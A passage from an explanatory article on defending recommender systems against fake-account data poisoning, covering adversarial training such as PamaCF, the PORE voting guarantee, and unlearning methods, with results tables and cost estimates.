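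The delay also slows the attacker's feedback. With weekly retraining, ten rounds of trial and error would take about 60 weeks instead of ten. But an attacker who plans everything in advance only has to wait. The delay also affects the operator, because the recommender would learn nothing from newcomers for five weeks, even if they were the first to try a new product. A video service that updates its model every few minutes could hardly delay all its data, though it could delay data from new accounts.

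### Adversarial training

Adversarial training does not try to identify fake users. During training, it shifts the model's own numbers in the most harmful direction and teaches the model to recommend well anyway:

training loss = L(θ) + λ × L(θ + Δ)

L is the ordinary error, and Δ is the shift, within a size limit, that increases the error most. An older version called APR applies the same limit to everyone. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) introduces PamaCF, which sets a limit for each user:

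limit for user u = ρ × logistic((length of p_u − average length) ÷ average length)

The limit is 0.5ρ for a user whose vector p_u has average length and 0.73ρ for a user whose vector is twice as long, because a longer vector can shift further before that user's recommendations get worse.

Accuracy rose here, although the usual worry is that robustness reduces it. The table shows recall, in per cent, for matrix factorisation on the Gowalla data with lists of 20.

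| Training | No attack | Under an optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.35 | 10.70 |
| With GraphRfi, a fraud detector | 10.43 | 10.50 |
| APR | 13.06 | 13.13 |
| PamaCF | 13.48 | 13.61 |

The detector, by contrast, reduced recall by about 8% of its original value. These averages can hide losses for some users. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) warns that preparing every user for the worst attack may harm the many users who are never attacked. PamaCF's preliminary experiment supports this warning, since recommendations improved up to a limit that varied by user and became much worse beyond it.

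An attack can succeed even when recall is high. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* used top-ten lists on MovieLens 1M to compare the success of Tang and colleagues' attack with that of SharpAP, an addition that makes the fake data work on a wider range of victims. The PCA filter removes suspected fake users, and APT adds the operator's own fake users to the recommender's training data.

| Attack | Victim | No defence | PCA filter | APT | PamaCF |
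|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | BPR | 0.0153 | 0.0136 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 |
| With SharpAP | BPR | 0.0362 | 0.0254 | 0.0279 | 0.0234 |
| Tang and colleagues | LightGCN | 0.0498 | 0.0463 | 0.0458 | 0.0445 |
| With SharpAP | LightGCN | 0.0626 | 0.0591 | 0.0574 | 0.0522 |

PamaCF was the most effective defence in every row, reducing the attack's success by 11% to 35%. But SharpAP was still more successful against PamaCF than the older attack was against no defence, so an attacker who switched to SharpAP would have gained more than the operator did by adding PamaCF. Mao and colleagues leave open whether such training would help against IndirectAD, which uses very few fake users.

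An ordinary training step computes one gradient. Adversarial training needs at least two, one to find Δ and one at the shifted point, so each step takes about twice as long. At the earlier estimate of $190,000 for training a model the size of OneRec, this could add $190,000 per run. PamaCF reduces the extra cost by training normally first and adding the adversarial steps at the end, and Zhang and Chen save time with GRO in the same way.

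Choosing a defence costs more than running it. Testing three defences against four attacks, with five training runs for each pair, takes 60 runs, which would cost $11.4 million on the full-size model. Most operators would test on a smaller model instead, but, like the attacker, they could not be sure that the results would transfer to the full-size one.

In *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, Xu, Wu and Lian (2023) briefly fine-tune the model on similar training data each time it makes recommendations for a user, without changing the original training process. They report that this weakens targeted poisoning without reducing accuracy. The extra computation happens at recommendation time, so a service with 100 million daily visitors would have to run at least 100 million small training jobs a day.

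### A guarantee based on voting

All the defences described so far can fail against an attack their designers didn't foresee. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that holds for any fake ratings. The attacker may know everything, including the model's parameters and every real rating, and each fake user may rate the whole catalogue. The only limit is on the number of fake users, e.

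PORE trains many small recommenders, each on s randomly chosen users. Each recommender votes for a few items for every user in its sample, and PORE shows each user the N items with the most votes. If there are few fake users, most samples contain none. PORE guarantees that at least r of the N items a user would have seen without an attack stay in the list.

To work out r for Alice, count the possible samples that contain both her and at least one fake user. Relative to the number of possible samples of real users only, these come to

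σ = s/(n + e) × C(n + e, s)/C(n, s) − s/n

where n is the number of real users and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s of them. MovieLens 1M has 6,040 users, and Jia and colleagues use samples of 500. One fake user gives σ = 500/5,541 − 500/6,040 = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points. Five give 4.46 points.

Suppose each small recommender gets one vote on what to recommend to Alice. Her ten recommended items have the invented vote shares 2.0%, 1.5%, 1.0%, 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.25%, 0.2% and 0.2%, and no other item has more than 0.05%. The shares add up to less than 100% because only 8.3% of the samples include Alice. To push out some of her items, the attacker has to raise the same number of other items above the highest vote share among the items pushed out.

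| Items pushed out | Share to overtake | Votes needed, in points | One fake user (0.75) | Five fake users (4.46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25% | 3 × 0.20 = 0.60 | Possible | Possible |
| 4 | 0.4% | 4 × 0.35 = 1.40 | Impossible | Possible |
| 6 | 0.6% | 6 × 0.55 = 3.30 | Impossible | Possible |
| 7 | 0.8% | 7 × 0.75 = 5.25 | Impossible | Impossible |

At least seven of Alice's items are therefore safe from one fake user, and at least four are safe from five fake users. In practice, PORE has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of small recommenders, which weakens the guarantee somewhat.

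The voting does little harm to recommendation quality. On MovieLens 1M, with samples of 1,000, the share of suitable items in the top ten fell from 27.0% to 26.3% for an item-based recommender and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% for BPR. The computation is a much larger burden. By default, PORE trains 100,000 small recommenders, which together process the equivalent of about 8,300 passes through the whole dataset. For the larger MovieLens 10M, Jia and colleagues reduced the number of recommenders to 1,000. On a large platform, training 1,000 recommenders on a tenth of the data each would cost as much as 100 full training runs, or $19 million at the OneRec estimate.

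The guarantee holds whatever ratings the fake users give, but an attacker can break it by buying more accounts. With 60 fake users, the common 1% budget, more than 99% of the samples that include Alice also include a fake user, and the guarantee no longer holds. Samples of 50 users would lower that figure to about 39%, but each recommender would then learn from only 50 people.

The guarantee also doesn't rule out the typical attack, in which a seller tries to promote a product. The seller needs only one place in Alice's list, and guaranteeing that seven items stay leaves three places open. Jia and colleagues cover attacks that make recommendations worse in general, and leave promotion to future work.

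### Removing poison after training

Deleting a fake account does not remove its influence on the model. The only certain remedy is to retrain from scratch without the fake data, which means paying for another full training run. In a system like ByteDance's, where large teacher models train the smaller student models that serve users, the operator may have to retrain a teacher and then all its students.

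Recommendation unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of chosen interactions without complete retraining. One approach uses the influence function to estimate the effect of removing an example instead of adding one. As before, the estimate is accurate only for small changes. In the earlier example, where all real users rated an item 0 and three fake users rated it 1, the correct score after removing the fake ratings is 0.

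| Real ratings | Score with fake ratings | Score after estimated removal | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.00596 | 0.00004 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.141 | 38% |

The shortcut works worst for obscure items, which are the ones a seller is most likely to promote.

The operator can also divide the users into groups, train a separate model on each and combine the results. To remove fake users, the operator then retrains only the models for the groups that contained them. With ten equal groups, removing one fake user takes about a tenth of the full training time. Three fake users assigned at random affect 2.7 groups on average, and 60 affect practically all ten, so after an attack with many accounts the operator has to retrain most or all of the models. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the users, which can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack.

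An operator who already used PORE could discard the small recommenders whose samples included a fake user. In the MovieLens setting, this would remove about 8% of them for one fake user and 35% for five, with no retraining. For 60 fake users, it would remove more than 99%, and the operator would have to retrain nearly all of them. None of these methods removes the influence of fake accounts that the operator has not found.
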